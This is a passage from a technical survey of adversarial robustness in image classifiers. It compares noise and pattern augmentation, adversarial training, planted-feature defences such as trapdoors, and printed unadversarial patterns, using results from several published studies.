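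Whether protection against one attack extends to another depends on the size of the changes as well as their direction. L2 and L-infinity attacks both make small changes to many pixels, so some transfer between them is expected, and the experiments with adversarial training showed it. Warping an image can change pixels along sharp edges by far more than the limits of either attack allow.

The network also needs a better feature to replace the one it learns to ignore. In the example with three features, ignoring one irrelevant feature fully protects against the other only if the weight moves to feature 1, the meaningful one. That is more likely when the meaningful feature is present in every training image and predicts the label on its own. When it is often hidden or ambiguous, training has to suppress all the irrelevant features together, and accuracy on the difficult images will probably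 fall.

If the ignored changes are at right angles to the changes that matter for the task, the network loses nothing useful by ignoring them, and the defence need not make it more sensitive to other attacks. Background colour might meet this condition when the network tells cars from ships by shape. It would not if most ships in the data are on blue water and the network needs the blue to recognise the blurred ones.

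Two attacks may work for the same reason even if their images look different. They may change the same non-robust feature, exploit the same overlap between stored features, or depend on the same overfitting. Training against one attack should weaken the other if it removes the shared cause. Nakkiran's attacks suggest checking for a shared cause by comparing how often each family of attacks fools separately trained networks. If one family often does and the other rarely does, the two probably exploit different weaknesses, and a defence against the first gives little reason to expect protection against the second.

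## Does training on images with added noise or patterns protect against new attacks?

Adding noise during training makes a linear model rely less on the inputs that the noise disturbs, without changing how it uses the others. People who add random noise, fractals or pieces of other photographs to a deep network's training images usually hope that the network will also become insensitive to many other irrelevant changes. This often makes the network more robust to random distortions, although it handles some of them worse. It gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst distortion, unless the training also includes attacks.

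### Does one kind of noise prepare a network for another?

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one distortion recognised pictures with that distortion better than people did, but this ability hardly carried over to other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

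Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to one they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight distortions in their training but scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

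Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, and pointed out that the earlier study had used far stronger noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise.

1. Take a batch of training images and leave half of them clean.
2. For every colour value in the other half, draw a random number from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and add it.
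3. Clip the results to the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

The best noise level, σ, was about 0.5, half the distance from black to white. Rusak and colleagues tested the network on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of random corruption at five strengths. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

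Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise. On the other 12, which include blur, snow and JPEG compression, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These averages imply that accuracy on the three noise types rose from about 27% to about 59%, so nearly two thirds of the total gain came from corruptions that closely resemble the training noise.

The noise-trained network was also more robust to uniform noise, which was not used in its training. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise makes a network misclassify half of the test images. For uniform noise, the required L2 norm rose from 39.1 to 74.9 with noise training, almost exactly the same increase as for Gaussian noise. Protection can therefore carry over from one noise type to another, at least when both add an independent random amount to every pixel.

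*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) repeated the leave-one-out test on CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, was left out of training, the network still scored 90.2% on it, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training. Training on other kinds of noise must have helped. But the networks of Geirhos and colleagues had also trained on a second kind of noise, so similarity between noise types can't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. The strength of the noise probably matters too. Geirhos and colleagues also added uniform noise only after turning the picture grey and cutting its contrast to 30%, and their networks were never given salt-and-pepper noise combined with that loss of contrast.

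### Gains on fine detail, losses on fog and contrast

An average over many corruptions can hide losses on some of them. Yin and colleagues explain these losses by splitting images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies and so contains relatively more fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

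Yin and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied randomly between 0 and 0.1. The table compares this network with others on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent. Speckle noise is random noise that is stronger in brighter pixels. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of simple alterations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because both appear in the test.

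| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise raises average accuracy by almost 6 points but lowers accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on reduced contrast. Adversarial training produces similar gains and losses. To test whether frequency explains this pattern, Yin and colleagues tested the networks on images with noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network when the noise was at the lowest frequencies, but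 it did much worse than both when the noise was at the highest.

In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on some corruptions other than noise and lowered it on others, with almost no change on average. Mean accuracy on the nine non-noise corruptions, out of twelve tested, was 53.5% with ordinary training and 53.7% with Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues gained about 5 points on their non-noise corruptions, so details of the training seem to matter a lot. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, used one fixed noise strength and started from a trained network, while Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every image.

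Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on fog, a low-frequency corruption, even if high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average energy as simulated fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest.

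Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad areas, because broad areas hold most of the information in a photograph. Another reason may be that simulated fog also fades the objects behind it, whereas the training noise was unrelated to the image. Matching the average energy at each frequency does not reproduce this fading.

AutoAugment avoids most of these losses, which suggests that variety helps more than the choice of any one kind of noise. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, although its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images. However, Yin and colleagues found that it made the network less robust at some frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the input gradient to measure which frequencies a network is sensitive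 to, and found that the pattern depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. Noise that suits one classifier may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are sensitive to changes at nearly every frequency. Attacks on these networks contain more fine detail than photographs do, but if blurring removes that detail, an attacker can search among coarser patterns instead. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason why JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, should not be expected to stop worst-case attacks.

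Noise training leaves a similar opening. Rusak and colleagues tested their networks against PGD and another gradient-based attack, using very small budgets. They also tested Adversarial Noise Training, their own method, in which a second network learns what kind of noise is most harmful:

1. The generator, a small network, turns random numbers into noise. Its design makes the noise at each pixel independent of the noise at other pixels.
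2. A scaling step gives the noise a fixed L2 norm.
3. The training program adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's average loss.
4. It then trains the classifier on half clean images and half noisy ones, some of them with noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle it.
5. From time to time it starts again with a fresh generator, in case the old one has become stuck.

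PGD computes a change for each image, whereas this generator can only set the distribution from which the program draws random noise for every image. The table gives accuracies in per cent, except in the third column, which gives the L2 norm of Gaussian noise that causes an error on half of the test images.

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise needed | L2 attack, budget 0.12 | L-infinity attack, budget 0.001 |
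|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial Noise Training | 75.7 | 136.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | not reported | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Noise training helps against these attacks without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the L-infinity attack can change each colour value by at most a quarter of one level, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 that researchers often use on ImageNet. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove the attack, because rounding would restore every original value. Even so, the attack cuts the noise-trained network's accuracy by 47 points, and the adversarially trained network's by only 2.

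Random noise has to be much larger than chosen noise to do similar damage, because little of it points in the direction that most changes the network's scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and random noise is spread over that many directions. The part along any single direction is typically smaller than the whole by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. If the network's scores change roughly linearly near the image, only the part along the gradient affects them. Gaussian noise with a norm of 39 then typically moves the score about as far as an attack with a norm of 39/388, or 0.1. This fits the result for the ordinary network, which loses nearly half of its correct answers to an L2 attack with a norm of 0.12.

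Adversarial Noise Training raised the tolerated noise from 74.8 to 136.7, but accuracy under the L2 attack rose by only 1 point. By the same rule, this training should have made the network far more robust to attacks than training with Gaussian noise did. The network seems to have learned to withstand typical noise while staying almost as sensitive in the few directions an attacker would choose. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

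### Mixing in fractals, patches and altered copies

Other methods replace independent noise with something more structured:

- AugMix applies several short chains of simple alterations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It blends the results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original. The training also penalises the network for giving different predictions on different versions of one image.
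- DeepAugment passes each image through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, after randomly disturbing that network's internal calculations. The output is the same scene with unusual distortions.
- PixMix picks a fractal or a similar structured picture and combines it with the training image, either by adding the two or by multiplying them. It repeats this a random number of times, sometimes using an altered copy of the training image instead of the fractal. The label stays the same.
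- CutMix cuts a random rectangle out of a second training image and pastes it into the first. The label is then split by area. For example, a cat picture with a piece of a dog picture over 30% of it counts as 70% cat and 30% dog.
- Mixup blends two whole images and splits the label in the same proportion.

The first three add material that contains no information about the label. CutMix and Mixup add material from a labelled photograph, which changes the correct label, so their results can't show the effect of adding uninformative material.

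AugMix does well against random corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that it reached 50.4% accuracy on the non-noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, about 3 points more than training with Gaussian noise, and raised accuracy on clean images to 77.5%. They caution that some of its alterations may overlap with those in the test. For instance, reducing the number of colour levels looks rather like JPEG compression.

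Results change when an attacker optimises the distortion rather than choosing it at random. Kang and colleagues found that snow optimised by their attack was fainter than heavy random snowfall yet did more damage. Kaufmann and colleagues compared random and optimised settings of their eight attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained with augmentation. The second column of the table below gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better and an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. The last two columns give accuracies in per cent.

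| Training | Corruption error | Eight attacks, random settings | Eight attacks, optimised (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L-infinity attacks, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 attacks, budget 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The three augmentation methods beat both kinds of adversarial training by at least 15 points when the settings are random, but lose by at least 5 points when the settings are optimised. Within this small group, the networks with the lowest corruption error are among the weakest under attack, so a good score on ImageNet-C is very weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks.

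Combining methods did not obviously help. AugMix and DeepAugment together have a UA2 of 1.8, lower than either alone in the table above. The combined figure is from a separate comparison in the same paper, which lists ordinary training at 1.0 instead of 1.6, so the results may not be strictly comparable. In both comparisons, AugMix and DeepAugment add at most 2 points to a score close to zero.

CutMix does better, with a UA2 of about 6 and higher accuracy on clean images than ordinary training (78.6% against 76.1%). But its protection is uneven:

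| Attack | Ordinary training | CutMix | L2 attacks, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 4.4 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Nearly two thirds of the gain over ordinary training comes from the elastic and wood attacks. CutMix beats L2 adversarial training against elastic warping, so it must do something that training on small pixel changes doesn't. But an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would use JPEG or kaleidoscope and succeed on almost every image.

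Part of the gain may also come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Among the ResNet-50 methods without adversarial training, CutMix, Mixup and Moex have the best UA2. Moex exchanges statistics of the network's internal features between two images and scores about the same as CutMix. All three methods train on split labels, which discourages the network from giving very confident predictions. This may usefully smooth the network's responses, but it also changes the gradients that the benchmark's plain PGD attacks follow. Running the eight attacks with several losses would help separate the two explanations.

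### Adding patterns to adversarial training

PixMix is more useful combined with adversarial training than on its own. Kaufmann and colleagues combined the two on CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1 | 15.0 |
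| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix alone may do slightly better than the first row shows, because the network in that row was much smaller than the other four. An ordinary network scores 7.4 in another of their tables. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 15.0 and 37.3, so PixMix is no substitute for adversarial training here.

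The other rows compare networks of the same size and give better evidence. PixMix adds 8 points of UA2 at the smaller attack budget and 6 at the larger one, and raises clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points at both. For the 4/255 network, adding PixMix gains almost twice as much UA2 as doubling the attack budget, which adds 4 points of UA2 and lowers clean accuracy by 5.

A likely reason is that the two methods train the network on different kinds of changes. L-infinity training makes the network less sensitive to any pattern of small pixel changes, including the most harmful one. PixMix adds large, structured changes that are far outside the L-infinity budget, but they aren't optimised to cause errors. Attacks that lay wood grain or polygons over a picture use changes that are large and structured, as in PixMix, but also optimised, as in L-infinity training.

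Some of the test attacks may also not be fully unseen, because fractals mixed into a photograph could look more like wood grain or coloured polygons than like warping. If most of the gain came from attacks that add such overlays, PixMix would be closer to training on a mild version of the test. The published comparison gives only the mean over the eight attacks, so checking this would require a breakdown by attack.

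### Learning which noise to add

In Adversarial Noise Training, the generator learns to make noise that harms the classifier. Meta Noise Generation (MNG), which Kaufmann and colleagues took from Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), gives its generator a different aim: to make noise from which the classifier learns to resist attacks. For each batch, it works roughly like this:

1. Choose one of several norm-bounded attacks at random and use it to attack the images.
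2. Have the generator produce a perturbation for each clean image.
3. Train a temporary copy of the classifier on the generator's images, then measure the copy's loss on the attacked images.
4. Adjust the generator to lower that loss.
5. Train the real classifier on the generator's images, with a penalty if its predictions differ between the clean, attacked and generated versions.

Step 3 makes the method "meta" because it scores the noise by how well a classifier does after learning from it. Steps 1 and 5 use attacked images, so MNG is a form of adversarial training with learned augmentation, and its success can't show that added noise works without attacked images.

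The size of MNG's advantage depends on the baseline. Its UA2 on CIFAR-10 is about 11 points higher than that of the L-infinity network in the same results. Kaufmann and colleagues quote a much lower baseline of 21.4, which looks doubtful because that network was supposedly trained with an L2 budget of 2 but still has 95.5% clean accuracy, almost the same as with ordinary training. Elsewhere in the paper, a network trained with half that budget has only 82.3% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 45.8, about 5 points below MNG's.

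Ordinary adversarial training on the much larger set of generated images matches MNG's UA2, and its clean accuracy is at least 3 points higher. A learned noise generator is therefore not the only way to reach this UA2, but it may still be useful when extra images are unavailable. These results also don't rule out combining the two methods.

### When augmentation can replace adversarial training

Augmentation is usually better than adversarial training for distortions that nobody chooses, such as rain, sensor noise and file compression, because they don't adapt to the network. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 29.1% accuracy, 10 points below ordinary training and 20 below training with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improved average accuracy, but by less than Gaussian noise or AutoAugment, and it lowered clean accuracy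 by 9 points. For such uses, the main task is to find a varied set of alterations and to check separately for losses in accuracy, especially on fog and contrast.

Augmentation might be enough against an attacker who can only try settings at random. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a random search for attack settings, with 1,000 tries per image, left mean accuracy at 74.1%, while following gradients cut it to 7.2%. But attackers don't always need gradients to do better than random search. Yin and colleagues lowered ImageNet accuracy to below 10% by adding a single wave pattern with an L2 norm of 24, which left the objects recognisable. An ordinary network tolerates Gaussian noise well above that size on half of the test images. An attacker who knew which frequencies usually work could use such a pattern without any access to the network.

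Once the attacker has the network, or can train a similar one, noise and patterns are worth using only alongside adversarial training. PixMix adds little computation to that training, because mixing two pictures requires no extra passes through the network, while every PGD step does. It also lets the defender train with a small attack budget, which preserves accuracy on clean images. But the evidence for this combination comes from one dataset and plain PGD attacks, and it covers only mean accuracy. A defender who expects an attacker to pick the most effective attack family would still need to measure whether PixMix improves the worst of the eight results.

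## Can planting predictive but meaningless features make a classifier more robust?

A defender could add patterns that, unlike noise and fractals, carry information about the correct label. For example, the defender could add one faint texture to every picture of a cat and another to every picture of a dog. The network would then have a second clue, which might still work if an attack alters the animal's shape.

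This works only if the network also keeps using the shape and the attacker cannot remove the pattern or copy it onto other images. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 use versions of the idea, but only one, which prints patterns on physical objects, gives the classifier a label-linked signal at test time.

### One pixel can displace an object's shape

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one pixel in each. The new pixel's position and colour varied slightly from image to image, around averages that depended on the image's class. A network could therefore classify an image from either the object or the pixel.

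They took a VGG-16 and a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet and continued training them on these images. Both were almost always right when the test images had the correct pixel. With another class's pixel, accuracy was at or below the 10% expected from guessing. With no added pixel it was close to 10%, although the ResNet-101 did somewhat better. An earlier version of the experiment, in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), used exactly the same pixel for every image in a class, and swapping the pixels cut accuracy to zero.

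Learning the shapes first did not stop a network from relying on the pixel. A VGG-16 first learned to classify unaltered CIFAR-10 images with nearly 90% accuracy. After more training on images with the pixel, its accuracy on images without it was close to chance. In another test, only three of the ten classes had a pixel. The network learned the other seven from the pictures themselves, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but still recognised the three by their pixels. Without the pixels, accuracy on those three classes fell below chance, probably because the network had learned that an image with no special pixel belongs to one of the other seven.

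The pixel reduced accuracy on images without it even when some training images also lacked it. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy on pixel-free images was around 70%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training. Accuracy was still below that of ordinary training when 70% of the training images had the pixel. Penalizing large weights made the drop in accuracy larger.

People seem to choose features differently from classifiers. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) found in *Feature blindness* that people learning new categories focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better.

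To make a network behave more like this, Malhotra and colleagues replaced its first layer with fixed filters that respond to edges and bars, as cells in the early visual cortex do. The network then largely ignored the pixel, but its accuracy on unaltered images dropped from about 95% to about 70%, partly because it received them in greyscale. The filters also block only fine patterns, so a broader planted feature would pass through them.

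These results rule out the simplest version of the defence, in which the defender plants a perfectly predictive feature in every training image. The network does no better than chance if the defender can't supply that feature at test time, and if the feature is present, an attacker can choose the predicted class by changing one pixel.

A test with small pixel changes could miss this weakness. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can't erase or create a bright pixel on a dark background, so a network that used only that pixel could look extremely robust in the test and have no robustness to an attack that changes a single pixel.

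Planted patterns can still improve accuracy when real images are scarce. Sang and colleagues cut four CIFAR-10 classes to a tenth of their training images. They then attacked images from the other six classes so that a network assigned them to the four rare ones, and added them to the training set with the new labels, doubling the number of images in each rare class. Average accuracy on the rare classes rose from 49.5% to 54.7%. This fits the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned useful patterns from attacked images. But the experiment did not measure robustness, and the method may well reduce it, because the added images train the network to rely on patterns that a small perturbation can create.

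### Rounding pixels and reading colours

Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, calculate the clue from the input, which avoids the problem of supplying it. For MNIST digits, their program sets every pixel value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1, then passes the result to the network. It does this without a label, both in training and at test time.

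Rounding works well on MNIST because about 82% of the pixels are nearly black and 8% nearly white. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. Only pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the 0.5 threshold. If the remaining 10% of pixels are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, about 59 of the 784 pixels in a picture fall in that range.

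An ordinary network had zero accuracy under PGD at this budget. The table gives the results for three defended networks, in per cent. Both adversarially trained networks were trained with a budget of 0.3.

| Defence | Clean images | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 98.9 | 74.6 | 64.1 |
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 89.7 | 34.9 |
| Both | 99.3 | 91.1 | 87.1 |

Raising the budget to 0.35 lets the attacker flip only about ten more pixels, so the networks with rounding lose much less accuracy than the one without. The network combining the two methods also trained faster, reaching 90% accuracy under attack after about 19 minutes, compared with 273 minutes for adversarial training alone.

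The figures for rounding alone may be less reliable. Rounding hides the gradient, so an attacker has to approximate it. Eykholt and colleagues describe doing this for the combined network, but not for the network with rounding alone. If their attack on that network used the true gradients, the 74.6% figure could be far too high.

The attacks were unseen only in limited senses. The network with rounding alone was trained without attacks, so any attack would have been new to it. The combined network was tested on the same L-infinity attack used in its training, but with a larger budget. Neither result shows robustness to another family of attacks, and the mechanism gives little reason to expect it. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, which rounding then turns white. That budget is less than a quarter of the L2 norm that an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3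 can reach.

For traffic signs, the program finds the sign, sorts its pixels into red, blue and yellow, and uses a weighted vote to pick the dominant colour. It accepts the network's answer only if signs of that type have that colour. If the network classifies a red stop sign as "keep left", which is a blue sign, the colours don't match and the system can refer the decision to a person.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop signs with an L-infinity budget of 8 colour levels, trying to make the network classify them as blue or yellow signs. The colour program still reported red for more than 93% of the successful attacks, but those attacks targeted only the network. When the researchers looked for changes within the same budget that would alter the reported colour, the program was stable on only about 75% of the stop signs. They attribute the failures to poor images, such as very dark ones.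 The colour check also can't stop an attack that changes the network's classification from one red sign to another, such as from "stop" to "do not enter".

The colour of a stop sign and the outline of a digit are meaningful to people, and the defender does not plant them. The method's success therefore supports using stable, meaningful features, but provides little evidence about arbitrary ones. Someone must also find such features, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that this may not be possible for every task.

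### Counter-perturbations stored in the network

*Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (Wen, Rios and Itti, 2020) stores the helpful signal inside the classifier. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, called a bias, to each sum. In the Beneficial Perturbation Network (BPN), the biases of the last few layers follow a different training rule. Each update moves a bias by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The stated aim is to lower that loss, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes pixels in the same way to raise it.

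The printed update formula doesn't match this description. It contains two minus signs that cancel, so the biases would move towards a higher loss. This makes it hard to know which rule the tested network followed.

Either way, the biases stay fixed after training, so the network adds the same numbers whatever the image shows and whether or not it has been attacked. The biases can shift the network's decisions in general, but they can't counter the particular change an attacker has made to one image, whereas a signal computed for each input might.

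The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained on clean images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs from 200 classes. Each attack can change an image by at most 0.3, measured in that attack's own norm.

| Dataset and network | Fast gradient sign | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 17.5 | 2.2 | 97.3 |
| MNIST, BPN | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 1.3 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
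| TinyImageNet, BPN | 52.4 | 44.4 | 16.2 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that a network whose biases follow the fast gradient sign method can resist PGD, an attack not used in its training. But L-infinity PGD searches the same perturbation set as the fast gradient sign method more thoroughly, so it is not a new attack family.

The L2 results also show that the search failed on TinyImageNet. If the squares of all the changes add up to at most 0.3², no single change can exceed 0.3. The L-infinity budget therefore allows every L2 attack in this test, and accuracy under the best L-infinity attack can be at most 16.2%. Accuracy under PGD was 44.4%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 28% of the test images. Under the L2 attack, BPN is only about 1 point better than the ordinary network.

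The size of the budget should also have raised doubts. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is about 77 colour levels, more than nine times the common 8/255. Wen and colleagues say that perturbations this large make FashionMNIST pictures of clothing hard for people to classify.

Even more strangely, in another of their experiments, both networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. After training on both clean TinyImageNet images and fast gradient sign attacks, BPN classified 66.8% of clean images and 88.2% of attacked ones correctly. The ordinary network trained the same way scored 66.6% and 85.8%. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a working attack can't raise accuracy.

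This is probably because the attack uses the correct label to choose its pattern, and the networks learned to predict the label from that pattern. The training attack had become a predictive but meaningless feature, like the planted pixel. A network trained this way may depend on a clue that disappears when the attacker uses another method.

### Weaknesses planted as traps

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant features that give the wrong label and use them to detect attacks. They call these features trapdoors. The defence works as follows:

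1. Choose the classes to protect and a separate pattern for each.
2. Add the pattern to randomly selected training images and change their labels to the protected class.
3. Train the network on these images together with ordinary ones.
4. Record how units inside the network respond to each pattern. This record is the trapdoor's signature.
5. At test time, compare the network's response to each input with the signatures, and raise an alarm if one is too similar.

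The training images without a pattern keep their correct labels, so the network still needs the objects' shapes to classify them. In the pixel experiment, by contrast, the pixel agreed with the correct label. Shan and colleagues report that training with the patterns barely affects how the network classifies normal images.

Attacks that follow gradients tend to find the easiest way to reach the wrong class. Suppose a change of size 5 can exploit a natural weakness to make the classifier label a cat as a dog, and a planted pattern of size 2 has the same effect. An attack that minimises the change will probably find something like the pattern, which the detector recognises. But the natural weakness still exists, so if changes up to size 8 are allowed, an attacker who knows about the planted pattern can search for a change that avoids it.

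Shan and colleagues tested the defence on general images, faces and traffic signs, and report high detection rates for several attacks, including PGD. The detector needs only the trapdoor signatures, not examples of attacks, so all these attacks were new to it. However, these attacks all make small changes to pixel values. An attack that warps the picture or adds snow might cause a misclassification without activating the units in the signature.

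The defence also depends on secrecy. In its threat model, the attacker can read the network's parameters but can't see the training data or the detector. If someone obtains the detector, the defender has to replace it and the trapdoors. An adaptive attacker is usually assumed to know about both the detector and the trapdoors.

An attacker can try to avoid the traps by copying the network, training the copy to forget them, and computing attacks on it. Shan and colleagues found that these attacks did not work on the protected network. But before publication they worked with an outside collaborator on attacks aimed at the defence's design, and they acknowledge that these weakened it. They offer only preliminary ideas for a remedy.

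In 2020, Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who takes the detector into account can get past the basic version of the trapdoor defence. The early results were therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know to avoid the trap.

### Helpful patterns on physical objects

Defenders can supply the label-linked signal most easily when they make or own the object. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues design patterns that make objects easier for a trained network to recognise. They use gradients as an attacker would, but adjust the pattern to lower the loss for the correct class. The pattern can be a patch on the object or a texture that covers it. For example, the owner of a landing pad could print a pattern on the pad to help a drone find it in fog.

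The network doesn't need retraining, so it keeps what it learned about the object's shape, unlike the networks in the pixel experiment. Nobody has to guess the label either, because the owner of a landing pad knows it is a landing pad. The tests mainly used corrupted images, bad weather and similar difficulties, which the defender may not have encountered before designing the pattern. They didn't include an attacker who searches for the most damaging change, so better recognition in fog is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

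A rough calculation suggests that such a pattern could also help against an attacker if it can change the image more than the attack can. A change of 8 levels per value can move a linear classifier's score on a CIFAR-10 image by about 96 times the average weight. If the pattern and the attack both have this limit, the attack cancels the pattern exactly. If the pattern can change each value by 32 levels, it adds about 386 times the average weight, and the attack removes only about 96 times.

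The defender has the advantage in this example only because it is allowed a larger change. That may be realistic when the owner can paint the whole object and the attacker can only alter the digital image slightly, but it is less realistic if the attacker can put a sticker on the object. A deep network is also not linear, and its response to a large pattern may drop sharply after a small change in the right place.

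### What happens when the attacker removes or forges the pattern

Planted features help only if the attacker has less control over them than the defender does. Suppose the object's shape gives the correct class a lead of 2 over the next class, a planted pattern adds another 2, and an attacker can cut the shape's contribution by 3.

| Situation | Lead before attack | Lead after attack |
|---|---|---|
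| No planted pattern | 2 | −1 |
| The attacker can't alter the pattern | 4 | 1 |
| The attacker can remove it | 4 | −1 |
| The attacker can replace it with another class's pattern | 4 | −3 |

The classifier is right when the lead is positive. If the attacker can remove the pattern, the defender gains nothing. If the attacker can forge another class's pattern, the defender is worse off, because the forged pattern adds 2 to the wrong class. The pattern may still help somewhat if changing it uses up part of the attacker's budget and leaves less for changing the shape.

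The table's figures hold only if the network still uses the shape as much as it did without the pattern. If training on the pattern reduces the shape's lead from 2 to 0.5, swapping the patterns gives a lead of −1.5, so the attacker can cause an error without changing the object.

Anyone who has the network can probably forge a planted feature easily. For each CIFAR-10 class, Sang and colleagues computed a single pattern that makes the network assign most images to that class. When they added each pattern to a blank image, the network gave the intended class with 100% confidence. Nobody had planted these patterns. If a defender trains a network to respond strongly to a pattern, an attacker should be able to use gradients to find that pattern or another with the same effect.

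Keeping the pattern secret helps only as long as the attacker can't query the network, copy the network or photograph a protected object. A photograph may be enough to reproduce a printed pattern. Someone could print the landing pad's pattern on a sheet and lay it over a hole, and a drone that relied on the pattern would try to land there.

The defender could replace the pattern with a code that is hard to forge, such as a digital signature printed as a barcode. But a program would then check the code instead of recognising the object, and an attacker could still copy a valid code onto another object or cover the code.

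A convincing test of a planted feature should include attackers who erase it, move it to an object of another class, and use gradients to search for substitutes. It should also measure accuracy on objects that never had the feature, since a classifier that relies on it may fail on them without any attack.

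## Can a signal added at test time cancel an unseen attack?

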